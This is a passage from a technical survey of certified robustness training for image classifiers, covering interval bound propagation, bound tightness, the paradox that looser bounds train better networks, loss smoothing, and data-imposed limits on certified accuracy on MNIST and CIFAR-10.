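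The bound error also affects training. Averaged over the four points, the network's true worst-case loss is 0.60, and scaling up the output weights and the constant together lowers it further. The average IBP loss is 0.82, and scaling them down lowers it. When they are all zero, the network scores both classes equally for every input, and the IBP loss is 0.69. Unless changes to the hidden weights reduce the bound error, gradient descent on the IBP loss pushes this robust network towards one that can't tell the classes apart. Researchers call this effect *over-regularisation*.

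### A boundary that loses a bend

Hidden weights that leave nothing to cancel remove the bound error. Consider

$$m = 1.7\,\max(0, x_1) + 0.65\,\max(0, x_2) - 1 .$$

Each ReLU receives a single input, so IBP is exact. The lower bound on $m$ is 0.02 at (1, 0) and 0.04 at (0, 2), and the upper bound at (0, 0) is −0.06. IBP therefore certifies all three points, though with small margins. But at (0, −2), both ReLUs output zero and $m = -1$, so the network predicts the wrong class.

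No choice of positive output weights can correct this, because the output never falls as $x_2$ rises, but the examples are in class A at $x_2 = -2$, class B at 0 and class A at 2. The new boundary still bends above (0, 0), but below the horizontal axis it runs straight down at $x_1 \approx 0.59$, without the lower diagonal that separated (0, 0) from (0, −2).

With IBP as the verifier, certified accuracy on the four points rises from 50% to 75%, while standard accuracy and true robust accuracy both fall from 100% to 75%. A complete verifier would have certified all four points on the original network. The example compares certificates and does not predict the path of training, since the new network's average IBP loss is 0.83, slightly above the original's 0.82. The loss rises more on the misclassified point than it falls on the other three combined.

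A larger network might recover the bend, and here one more ReLU is enough:

$$m = 6\max(0, x_1-0.4) + \max(0, x_2-0.4) + \max(0, -x_2-0.4) - 1 .$$

IBP certifies each of the four points on this network with a margin of at least 0.2. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about training. Gradient descent on the IBP loss reaches zero robust training error with high probability if the network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer and the radius is small enough.

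### When interval bounds are exact

Mao and colleagues work out in general which weights make IBP exact. They start with deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices and no activation functions. The previous section's formulas for the true radius and the IBP radius extend to any number of layers. Mao and colleagues call a network *propagation invariant* if the two radii are equal for every input box.

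In a network with one hidden layer, an input $j$ affects an output $i$ along one path through each hidden unit $k$, and the strength of the path is the product $W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}$. The true effect of the input is the sum of these products, while IBP adds up their sizes. The two agree exactly when

$$\Big|\sum_k W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big| \;=\; \sum_k \Big|W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big| ,$$

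which means that no two paths from the same input to the same output may have opposite signs. In the original worked network, $x_2$ reaches the output with strength +1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$, which breaks the rule. That pair of opposite paths also produced the two diagonals of the wedge.

The condition restricts the network's overall input-output matrix more than it may seem. Take two inputs $j$ and $j'$ and two outputs $i$ and $i'$, and suppose that all the weights involved are nonzero. For any hidden unit $k$, the four paths that connect these inputs and outputs multiply to

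$$\big(W^{(2)}_{ik}\, W^{(2)}_{i'k}\, W^{(1)}_{kj}\, W^{(1)}_{kj'}\big)^2 > 0 .$$

Under propagation invariance, each path has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output. The product of the four total effects is then positive too, so any three of their signs determine the fourth. Mao and colleagues conclude that, in a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. Only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs can therefore be chosen independently, or 19 of 100 for $d = 10$.

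Suppose brightening one pixel raises the logit for "cat" and lowers those for "dog" and "ship". Brightening any other pixel must then either do the same or lower "cat" and raise the other two. No pixel can raise "cat" and "ship" and lower "dog", even if classifying the images correctly requires it. Adding layers creates more paths between each input and output, and all of these paths must change the output in the same direction.

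The sign rule requires nonzero weights, and in a ReLU network it holds only locally, among the units that are active near a given input, so signs may differ from one region of the input space to another. The three-unit network above depends on both exceptions because each unit has one nonzero input weight and different units are active around (0, 2) and (0, −2).

### Tightness before and after training

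Few useful networks are exactly propagation invariant, so Mao and colleagues study how close they come. For a linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and random Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected true width to the expected IBP width is

$$\tau(n) \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}} ,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A sum of $n$ terms with random signs grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, because many of them cancel. The sum of their sizes grows as $n$. With 500 hidden units the tightness is about 0.056.

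The ratio falls exponentially with depth. For $L$ layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $n$ units, it is at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. Seven layers of 500 units give at most $0.056^3$, so the expected IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. In wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the tightness is about $\sqrt{2}$ times higher, because half of the units are inactive and add nothing to either width. The scale of the initial weights cancels out of the ratio, so an initialisation that keeps IBP boxes from growing with depth, as is common in certified training, doesn't make them tighter.

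An untrained network is thus far from propagation invariant, and IBP training has to make it much more so. Mao and colleagues prove that training moves the network in this direction. They subtract the ordinary loss from the IBP loss, which leaves the part due to the radius, and show that a small gradient step on this part can't lower the tightness. The theorem covers linear networks and assumes that a change in the weights has a much larger relative effect on the IBP radius than on the true radius. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

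For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute the tightness in a vanishingly small box around each example, where no unit switches on or off. On a small digit network, they compared this local value with the exact value from a mixed-integer solver. The mean error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius and 2.2% at twice that radius.

The table gives their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. The SABR training method applies IBP only to a small box around an input found by an attack.

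| Training | ε | Tightness | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

If a network is linear around an image, $\varepsilon/\tau$ is roughly how far away the decision boundary must be for IBP to certify the image. For the PGD-trained network for 2/255, this distance is about 2,000/255, nearly eight times the full range of a pixel. For the IBP-trained network, it is 2.5/255, so little of the distortion after IBP training has to come from pushing the boundary farther away than 2/255. The weights have adapted to the bound, and the restriction on their signs now limits the shape of the boundary.

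At the smaller radius, 2/255, most of this adaptation is unnecessary for certification. COLT, which trains without interval bounds, has a tightness of only 0.009 on the same architecture. Its certified accuracy, which Mao and colleagues take from earlier literature, is 60.7%, more than nine points above IBP's. Branch and bound can evidently certify many images on networks for which interval bounds are almost useless. At 8/255, IBP has the higher certified accuracy, 31.0% compared with 26.7% for COLT.

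Certified training methods differ in more than tightness, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Mao and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment that varied only the size of SABR's small box, on CNN7 at ε = 2/255. As they shrank the box from the full radius to 0.4 times that radius, tightness fell to below 0.5, and both standard and certified accuracy rose. In this range, the extra regularisation from a larger box lowered standard accuracy without improving certified accuracy.

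In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured certified accuracy on the training images. It peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network can represent more functions. Overfitting can't explain a drop on the training images. Tightness rose again beyond seven layers, which they read as a sign of stronger regularisation.

A later benchmark supports the distinction between small and large radii. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main certified-training methods with one code base and carefully tuned settings. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, close to 0 for the best. At the larger radii, the relation was unclear, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

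### Certified against adversarial training

Adversarial training also makes networks more robust but lowers their standard accuracy, so comparing certified training with ordinary training can't show how much of the drop comes from the bounds. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared certified training with adversarial training. If certified training lowered accuracy only because it made networks more robust, its networks should at least withstand attacks better than adversarially trained ones.

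The experiments used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network trained on TinyImageNet. Certified training used the Wong–Kolter bound, IBP, CROWN-IBP and Fast IBP, a version of IBP with a shorter training schedule. Adversarial training used ten attack steps per example. The evaluation measured accuracy under the version of AutoAttack that takes the most computation. The CIFAR-10 results below are converted from error rates.

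| ε | Standard: adversarial | Standard: Fast IBP | Under attack: adversarial | Under attack: Fast IBP | Under attack: Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 64% | 62.2% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| 4/255 | 81% | 55% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| 8/255 | 76% | 46% | 30.2% | 32.5% | 22.5% |

At perturbation radii of 2/255 and 4/255, the networks with certified training had lower standard accuracy and lower accuracy under attack. The Wong–Kolter bound did better than the interval methods at 2/255 and much worse at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, De Bartolomeis and colleagues report gaps of up to 35 points in standard accuracy and 20 points in accuracy under attack.

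MNIST was an exception, with Fast IBP more accurate under attack than adversarial training. Fast IBP reached 94.2% and adversarial training 90.5% at ε = 0.3, and they reached 89.6% and 67.9% at ε = 0.4. This advantage depends partly on how well the adversarial training works. At ε = 0.3, Mao, Balauca and Vechev obtained 93.83% with PGD training, 94.66% with the best certified-training method, and 95.02% with EDAC, a more recent adversarial method.

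AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound may be much looser for adversarially trained networks than for the others. In the CIFAR-10 results that Mao, Balauca and Vechev report at 2/255, the IBP-trained network had 56.10% accuracy under attack and 55.99% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The PGD-trained network had 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The 16-point gap between the networks under attack therefore probably overstates the gap in true robust accuracy, by an unknown amount.

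De Bartolomeis and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They let the adversary change an image only along one of $k$ fixed random directions, up to a given length, so a search along each line finds the exact worst case. On CIFAR-10, they used this search to train one network on the true worst-case loss and trained another on the Wong–Kolter bound of that loss. With the largest number of directions, training on the bound lowered standard accuracy by up to 15 points and robust accuracy by up to 5 points. Both networks faced the same perturbations and so needed the same shift, which means the difference comes from training on the bound. However, these perturbations are unlike the ε-box, so the effect may differ in size there.

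The gap was larger on an artificial problem whose two classes lie on concentric spheres in ten dimensions. A boundary around the inner sphere has to bend in every direction, much as the wedge in the worked example has to enclose (0, 0) from above and below. With a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, the certified-training network's accuracy was lower by up to 25 points (standard) and 45 points (robust). The gap widened with the radius, when the spheres were closer together, and with the number of directions, since having more directions makes it more likely that one points towards the boundary.

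De Bartolomeis and colleagues trace all three effects to unstable ReLUs, where relaxations lose most of their precision. A more curved boundary needs more linear pieces, so more ReLUs switch near the examples. The relaxed set of outputs can then extend across the ideal boundary even when the true set does not, as happens with IBP at (0, 0) in the worked network. When it does, training penalises a boundary that is already in the right place. The number of unstable ReLUs rose in all three experiments, but this evidence is correlational because, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge, they could not change that number while keeping everything else fixed.

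### How far away is the boundary?

The most direct test for excess shift would measure the distance from each image to the boundary and compare it with ε. Exact methods can measure this distance for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) formulates the search for the nearest adversarial example as an optimisation problem that a general solver can handle, and *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses formal verification to find that example. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, studies how the critical radius, the largest at which an image is still safe, varies across images. Adversarial training improved this distribution in most cases. For some networks on CIFAR and on traffic signs, complete verification took so much computation that Bosman and colleagues could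 determine the distribution only roughly.

Few direct measurements of this kind exist for networks with certified training. The distance comparison by Salman and colleagues, described in the previous section, covers only ten digit images and provides little evidence about photographs.

Excess distance to the decision boundary also occurs in training without bounds. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), adversarial training increases the margin in adversarial directions by more than robustness needs, and more examples have these excess margins as ε grows. The paper suggests this might explain part of the loss in standard accuracy. Attributing a large distance in a certified-training network to the bounds would therefore require comparing it with the distance in an adversarially trained network.

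The accuracies in *CTBENCH* allow a coarser comparison. An image that a network classifies correctly but not robustly has the boundary within ε. On CIFAR-10, the share of such images among the correctly classified ones is:

| ε | Training | Misclassified | Correct, with the boundary within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 11% | at least 18% of correct images |
| 2/255 | IBP | 33% | 17% of correct images |
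| 8/255 | PGD | 21% | at least 54% of correct images |
| 8/255 | IBP | 51% | 27% of correct images |

At 2/255, the images that the IBP-trained network classifies correctly are hardly farther from the boundary by this measure than the other network's, but it misclassifies three times as many images. At 8/255, the images it gets right are more often at least the required distance from the boundary, but it misclassifies more than half of all test images. The comparison is rough because the two networks get different images right, and those that the IBP-trained network gets right may be easier.

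Evidence on the shape of the boundary is indirect too. Mao, Balauca and Vechev drew 50 perturbed copies of each digit from its box and counted the ReLUs that switched on or off between copies. With training and testing at ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many switching ReLUs as the EDAC-trained network. A ReLU network's boundary can bend only where a unit switches, so the lower count is consistent with a boundary that has fewer bends. But the box of a robust image contains no boundary, so the count reflects how close to linear the logits are near the examples, and the boundary could still bend farther out.

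## Why do looser bounds train better networks?

On an ordinary network, interval bounds (IBP) certify fewer images than any other common relaxation. But networks trained with IBP often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues and several later groups noticed this, and Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied it systematically in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

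### The paradox in numbers

Jovanović and colleagues ranked the relaxations by applying each one to the same ordinarily trained digit network. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images certified at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07 and took the area under the curve. They then trained the same three-layer architecture with each relaxation and certified each resulting network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it.

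| Relaxation | Area under the curve, ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ gives the same bound as Wong and Kolter's method. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions for everything else, so its bounds are at least as tight as IBP's for any weights. Certifying the best IBP weights with hBox would therefore certify at least as many images as IBP does. This means that better weights for hBox existed than the ones training found.

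That argument doesn't apply to CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on ordinary networks but not on all of them. On a fully connected network trained with IBP at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 74.0% of the images, while CROWN and DeepZ each certified at most 25.5%. On the CROWN-trained network, IBP certified none of the images.

At large radii, IBP was best on five of six combinations of dataset and network, though some of its leads were small. On the fully connected digit network, its best run beat CROWN-IBP by 74.0% to 70.5%, but its ten runs averaged 70.7%. On the convolutional network, all ten IBP runs reached at least 85.0%, well above CROWN-IBP's 75.4%.

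The paradox also depends on the radius. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% on the fully connected network, compared with 89.5% for IBP, and the two were almost equal on the convolutional network. A full explanation has to account for why tight bounds fail mainly when ε is large.

### Jumps in the loss

One explanation is that some tight bounds change abruptly when a weight changes slightly. Jovanović and colleagues show this with a single ReLU and a single weight $w$:

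$$h = \max(0,\,x+w)+1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1 .$$

For $w$ between −1 and 1 the ReLU is unstable, with its input in $[w-1,\,w+1]$. As $w$ rises above 0, the positive side of this interval becomes the longer one and CROWN switches the lower line from slope 0 to slope 1, so the lower bound is

$$\underline{h}(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \le 0,\\ w & \text{if } w > 0. \end{cases}$$

Moving $w$ from 0 to 0.01 drops CROWN's bound from 1 to 0.01, but the true minimum is 1 for every $w$ up to 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN is looser here because its rule doesn't take the final bound into account. In the worked network from the earlier sections, both ReLUs are at this switching point around (0, 0), so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump there too.

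hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Take two identical copies of the ReLU above and subtract one from the other. The difference is always 0, but while the units are unstable hBox gives each a separate interval, and its lower bound on the difference approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ both units become exact and cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

The IBP and DeepZ bounds have no jumps. DeepZ gives the upper and lower bounding lines of a ReLU the same slope, $u/(u-l)$. As the unit becomes stable, this slope moves gradually to 1 or 0, and both lines merge into the exact ReLU output.

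Jumps in the bound are a problem for gradient descent because the gradient on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side. Jovanović and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny random network, using gradient steps to raise the lower bound of one output. With CROWN, one step crossed a jump where the bound dropped sharply, and the search settled at a worse value than with IBP, although CROWN's bound had better values elsewhere. They picked the network that showed the effect best, so the demonstration shows that such failures occur but not that they are common.

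Their experiment with deliberately loosened intervals is stronger evidence. In one version, they widened every ReLU's input interval by a constant ω at both ends, which keeps the loss continuous. In another, they widened each end by an amount that follows a sawtooth between 0 and ω, so the bound jumps at every tooth. Making the teeth finer adds jumps but keeps the average looseness about the same.

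With ω = 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on the convolutional digit network. The coarsest sawtooth did slightly better, at 81.8%, because it widens the intervals less. The finest sawtooth fell to 57.0%. With ω = 0.01, where the jumps are tiny, all versions reached between 85.4% and 86.2%. Jumps can therefore substantially lower certified accuracy on their own if they are large and frequent enough. This experiment doesn't show whether CROWN's jumps are.

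### Sensitivity

DeepZ has no jumps but still does badly, so Jovanović and colleagues propose a second property, *sensitivity*, to explain why. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. These functions are piecewise linear for IBP, but for DeepZ they contain the slope $u/(u-l)$, whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ. The next layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators, and putting them over a common denominator raises the degree of the polynomials. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can arise.

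For $M$ units per layer and $B$ further ReLU layers after the first, the sensitivity of DeepZ and CROWN is at most

$$2\cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1} .$$

With two hidden layers of 100 units, this limit is 60,000. For CROWN-IBP it is 20,100, because the hidden intervals come from IBP. For IBP and hBox, the sensitivity is exactly 1. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. These numbers are worst-case limits and don't account for the size of the coefficients, so a high value makes a rugged landscape possible but not certain.

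On the convolutional digit network, less sensitive relaxations generally did better. IBP and hBox did best, followed by CROWN-IBP and then the other two. On the fully connected network, however, hBox came last with 57.0%, even though it is insensitive. IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive, which is consistent with its success, but these two properties don't predict how the others will rank.

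Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations directly, using many other combinations of upper and lower lines. None of these variants outperformed IBP, and improving one property usually harmed another. For example, always giving CROWN's lower line slope 1 removes the jump at the old switching point but creates a new one where a unit becomes inactive.

### Smoothness of the loss landscape

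Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by measuring the loss during training. They used three measures, all of which are larger when the landscape is rougher:

- the change in loss along the gradient direction, up to five times the normal step;
- the distance between the gradients at two successive steps, $\lVert \nabla L(\theta_{t+1}) - \nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert$;
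- the cosine distance between those gradients, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

In one experiment, the perturbation radius was raised gradually from 0 to 8/255 during training on CIFAR-10. While the radius was small, tighter bounds gave lower losses, as expected: 0.85 with the Wong–Kolter bound, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP and 1.64 with IBP. At the full radius, IBP had the lowest loss. Throughout training, the loss varied little along the gradient direction with IBP, but varied a lot with the other two bounds.

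Lee and colleagues trace the difference to the coefficients $A$ in the linear bound $Ax + d$, which change with the weights. They prove an upper limit on the change in the loss gradient, and this limit grows with how fast $A$ varies. IBP uses lines of slope zero, so its $A$ is always zero and the terms involving $A$ vanish from the limit. The proof assumes that $d$ changes smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that this is false for CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox because of their jumps, so the theorem cannot explain most of the relaxations in question.

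As a remedy, Lee and colleagues keep the tight upper line but try to give more of the unstable ReLUs a lower line of slope zero, so that $A$ varies less. The table shows certified accuracy, converted from error rates, for their smaller CIFAR-10 network.

| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong–Kolter | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
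| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The most informative comparison is with CROWN-IBP. In the training run at 8/255, it and the smoother method started from the same loss of 1.20, so their bounds were about equally tight at that point, but the smoother method ended more than five points higher. Its lead over IBP is much smaller, 1.25 points at 8/255 and 0.39 at 16/255. At 2/255, the rougher Wong–Kolter bound was still the best of the four.

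### Smoothing the loss over the weights

All of these experiments change the relaxation, and a different relaxation usually differs in tightness as well as smoothness. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the relaxation and changed the way training uses it. Instead of the loss at the current weights θ, they minimise its average over nearby weights:

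$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

The noise applies to the weights and only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary one. Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to the images.

Averaging replaces the jump in the bound with a slope. In the one-ReLU example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound is about 0.85 at $w=-0.1$, 0.54 at $w=0$ and 0.27 at $w=0.1$. The original gradient at $w=-0.1$ was zero, but the smoothed gradient there shows that the bound falls as $w$ increases. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original grows extremely fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower.

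Too much smoothing also removes the minima that training is meant to reach. On one small network, σ = 0.000001 left the CROWN loss jagged, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. But in actual training, values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best, so such loss plots are a poor guide to choosing σ.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. *Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration* (PGPE) needs only loss values. It draws random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and combines the differences:

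$$\hat g \;\propto\; \sum_i \epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big].$$

PGPE uses no derivatives, so it works even with bounds that aren't differentiable, such as those of α-CROWN. But 256 evaluations explore at most 128 directions, while even the small networks in these experiments have thousands of weights.

*Randomized gradient smoothing* (RGS) computes ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights and averages them. Two samples per step were enough, so it only doubles the computation needed for training. However, the averaged gradients don't account for jumps in the loss. At $w=0$ in the example, half of the samples fall where the gradient is 0 and half where it is 1, so RGS gives a slope of +0.5, while the smoothed curve's slope there is about −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss. Any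 improvement from RGS is therefore weak evidence that jumps were the problem, and may come from averaging out the smaller bumps.

### Do tight bounds win once the loss is smooth?

They do at small radii, in networks of up to about 1.25 million weights. At large radii they have not overtaken IBP-based training.

The PGPE experiments used a three-layer network with 5,200 weights for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the results don't depend on how well a network suits a particular bound. The tightest relaxation, which they call DeepPoly, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

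| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

IBP wins in all four rows with ordinary gradients, but CROWN wins in all four with PGPE, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Part of this reversal, however, comes from IBP doing three to four points worse with PGPE. Because PGPE is slow, each run started from an adversarially trained network. Interval bounds are extremely loose on such a network, which may have put IBP at a disadvantage. CROWN with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients by 0.30 and 1.26 points at the small radii but trails it by about three points at the large ones.

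Replacing CROWN with the tighter α-CROWN bound helped only slightly. On a digit-classification network with 1,100 weights, PGPE reached 85.00% with CROWN and 85.15% with α-CROWN, which was limited to one step of slope optimisation. IBP with ordinary gradients reached 82.46%.

RGS made it possible to train larger networks. The next table compares it with IBP and with MTL-IBP, which adds an IBP loss to a loss from an attack. A dash means Balauca and colleagues give no figure.

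| Data and ε | Weights | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.25 million | – | 97.17% | – | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
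| MNIST, 0.3 | 166,000 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 281,000 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

At the small radii, CROWN with RGS is the best method on every network. It also improves standard accuracy, which reaches 72.64% on the larger CIFAR-10 network, compared with 70.60% for MTL-IBP. Smoothing explains only part of these results. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, CROWN without smoothing already beats IBP by almost eight points, and RGS adds another 1.75. The paradox did not occur in that case, which agrees with the earlier finding that it rarely appears at small radii.

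Balauca and colleagues suggest that, at the large radii, a network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN's bounds provide to become certifiable. Their own figures fit this poorly, because they show that the CROWN-trained network is less robust, not just harder to verify. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 25.93%, so even a perfect verifier would have raised its certified accuracy by less than a point, leaving it below the 29.12% certified for the IBP-trained network.

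Starting from IBP-trained weights closed most of the gap. Further training with CROWN and RGS then gave 29.25% at 8/255, and 88.69% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, level with MTL-IBP. Training with the tight bound can evidently reach good weights if it starts near them, which suggests that RGS smoothing leaves part of the optimisation problem unsolved. Balauca and colleagues also say that jumps, roughness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

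### The cost of tight bounds

Training some of the three-layer networks with PGPE took more than a week on eight graphics processors. For the five-layer digit network, Balauca and colleagues estimate that PGPE needs 40 processor-hours per pass over the training data, compared with one for RGS.

RGS still takes a lot of compute because it relies on CROWN's bounds. On the smaller five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it takes 2.2 processor-hours per pass, or about 350 for the full 160 passes. MTL-IBP takes a little over three hours in total on the same type of processor, and its certified accuracy is 1.1 percentage points lower.

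The standard network, CNN7, has about 17 million weights for CIFAR-10, and training it on CROWN's bounds took too much compute. With RGS, CROWN reached 59.34% at 2/255 on a network with a fourteenth as many weights, more than IBP's 55.99% on CNN7. But MTL-IBP can train the full CNN7 because its interval bounds take little compute, and it reaches 63.24% there.

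## Is the lost accuracy unavoidable?

The highest certified accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is 63.24%, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the unperturbed images correctly. Three limits could explain this gap. The classes may lie so close together that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. If such classifiers exist, there may be no network that computes one in a form the relaxation can verify. If such networks exist, training may fail to find them.

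### Does the data set a limit?

Some images are ambiguous. If pictures that look exactly like a given one show a cat nine times out of ten and a dog otherwise, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the *Bayes error*,

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_k p(k \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness raises this error. A robust classifier has to give an image's label to the whole box around it, which they model by moving every image to a random point in its box. This smears the classes into each other and can never lower the Bayes error. On two artificial datasets with two inputs, Moons and Chan, smearing with ε = 0.15 raised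 it from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

Zhang and Sun use the smeared classes to compute an upper limit on certified accuracy that should hold for every classifier. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, and the best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%. If the limit is right, certified training can improve on that result by only 4.65 percentage points at most.

The weak point of the derivation is its first claim, that training for robustness amounts to fitting the smeared data. Robustness depends on the worst point in each box, but smearing tests a classifier at only one random point. A classifier that is right in the whole box is also right at a random point in it, so robust accuracy still can't exceed the best accuracy on smeared data. For Moons, this limits robust accuracy to 90.76%. The formula behind the published limits gives a stricter limit of 85.72%,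 because it also counts every smeared input near the boundary as an error.

That extra step can count errors that don't exist. Suppose that class A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, class B evenly between 1.9 and 2.9, and ε = 0.4. A boundary at 1.45 is more than 0.4 from every input, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. But smearing moves some inputs of class A up to 1.4 and some of class B down to 1.5. The formula requires a further gap of 0.4 between the smeared classes, so it gives an unavoidable error of 5.6%. This amounts to requiring a gap of 3ε between the original classes, when 2ε is enough for robustness.

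The figure for CIFAR-10 also depends on an estimate of how each class is distributed over 3,072 colour values. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which replaces each known image with a small cloud of probability, so the estimated overlap between two classes depends partly on how wide the clouds are.

### How far apart are the classes?

A more direct test is to measure the distance $g$ between the two closest images with different labels, where distance is the largest difference in any colour value. If $g > 2\varepsilon$, giving every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset classifies the whole dataset robustly. A perturbed image is at most $\varepsilon$ from its original and at least $g-\varepsilon$, which is greater than $\varepsilon$, from every image of another class, so the nearest image still has the right label.

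At ε = 2/255, a conflict therefore requires two images with different labels that differ by at most four steps out of 255 in each of their 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, the limit is sixteen steps. Such images would be nearly identical. Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that real datasets may be well separated in this sense. They reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators did not settle on a single label for more than a third of CIFAR-10 inputs.

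This reply shows that some images are ambiguous, but ambiguity lowers the accuracy of all classifiers, robust or not. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of their two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the 32.5% error that they call unavoidable on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from classes lying close together. A wide gap between classes in a finite dataset doesn't fully prove that the lost accuracy is avoidable, because unseen images from different classes could lie closer together.

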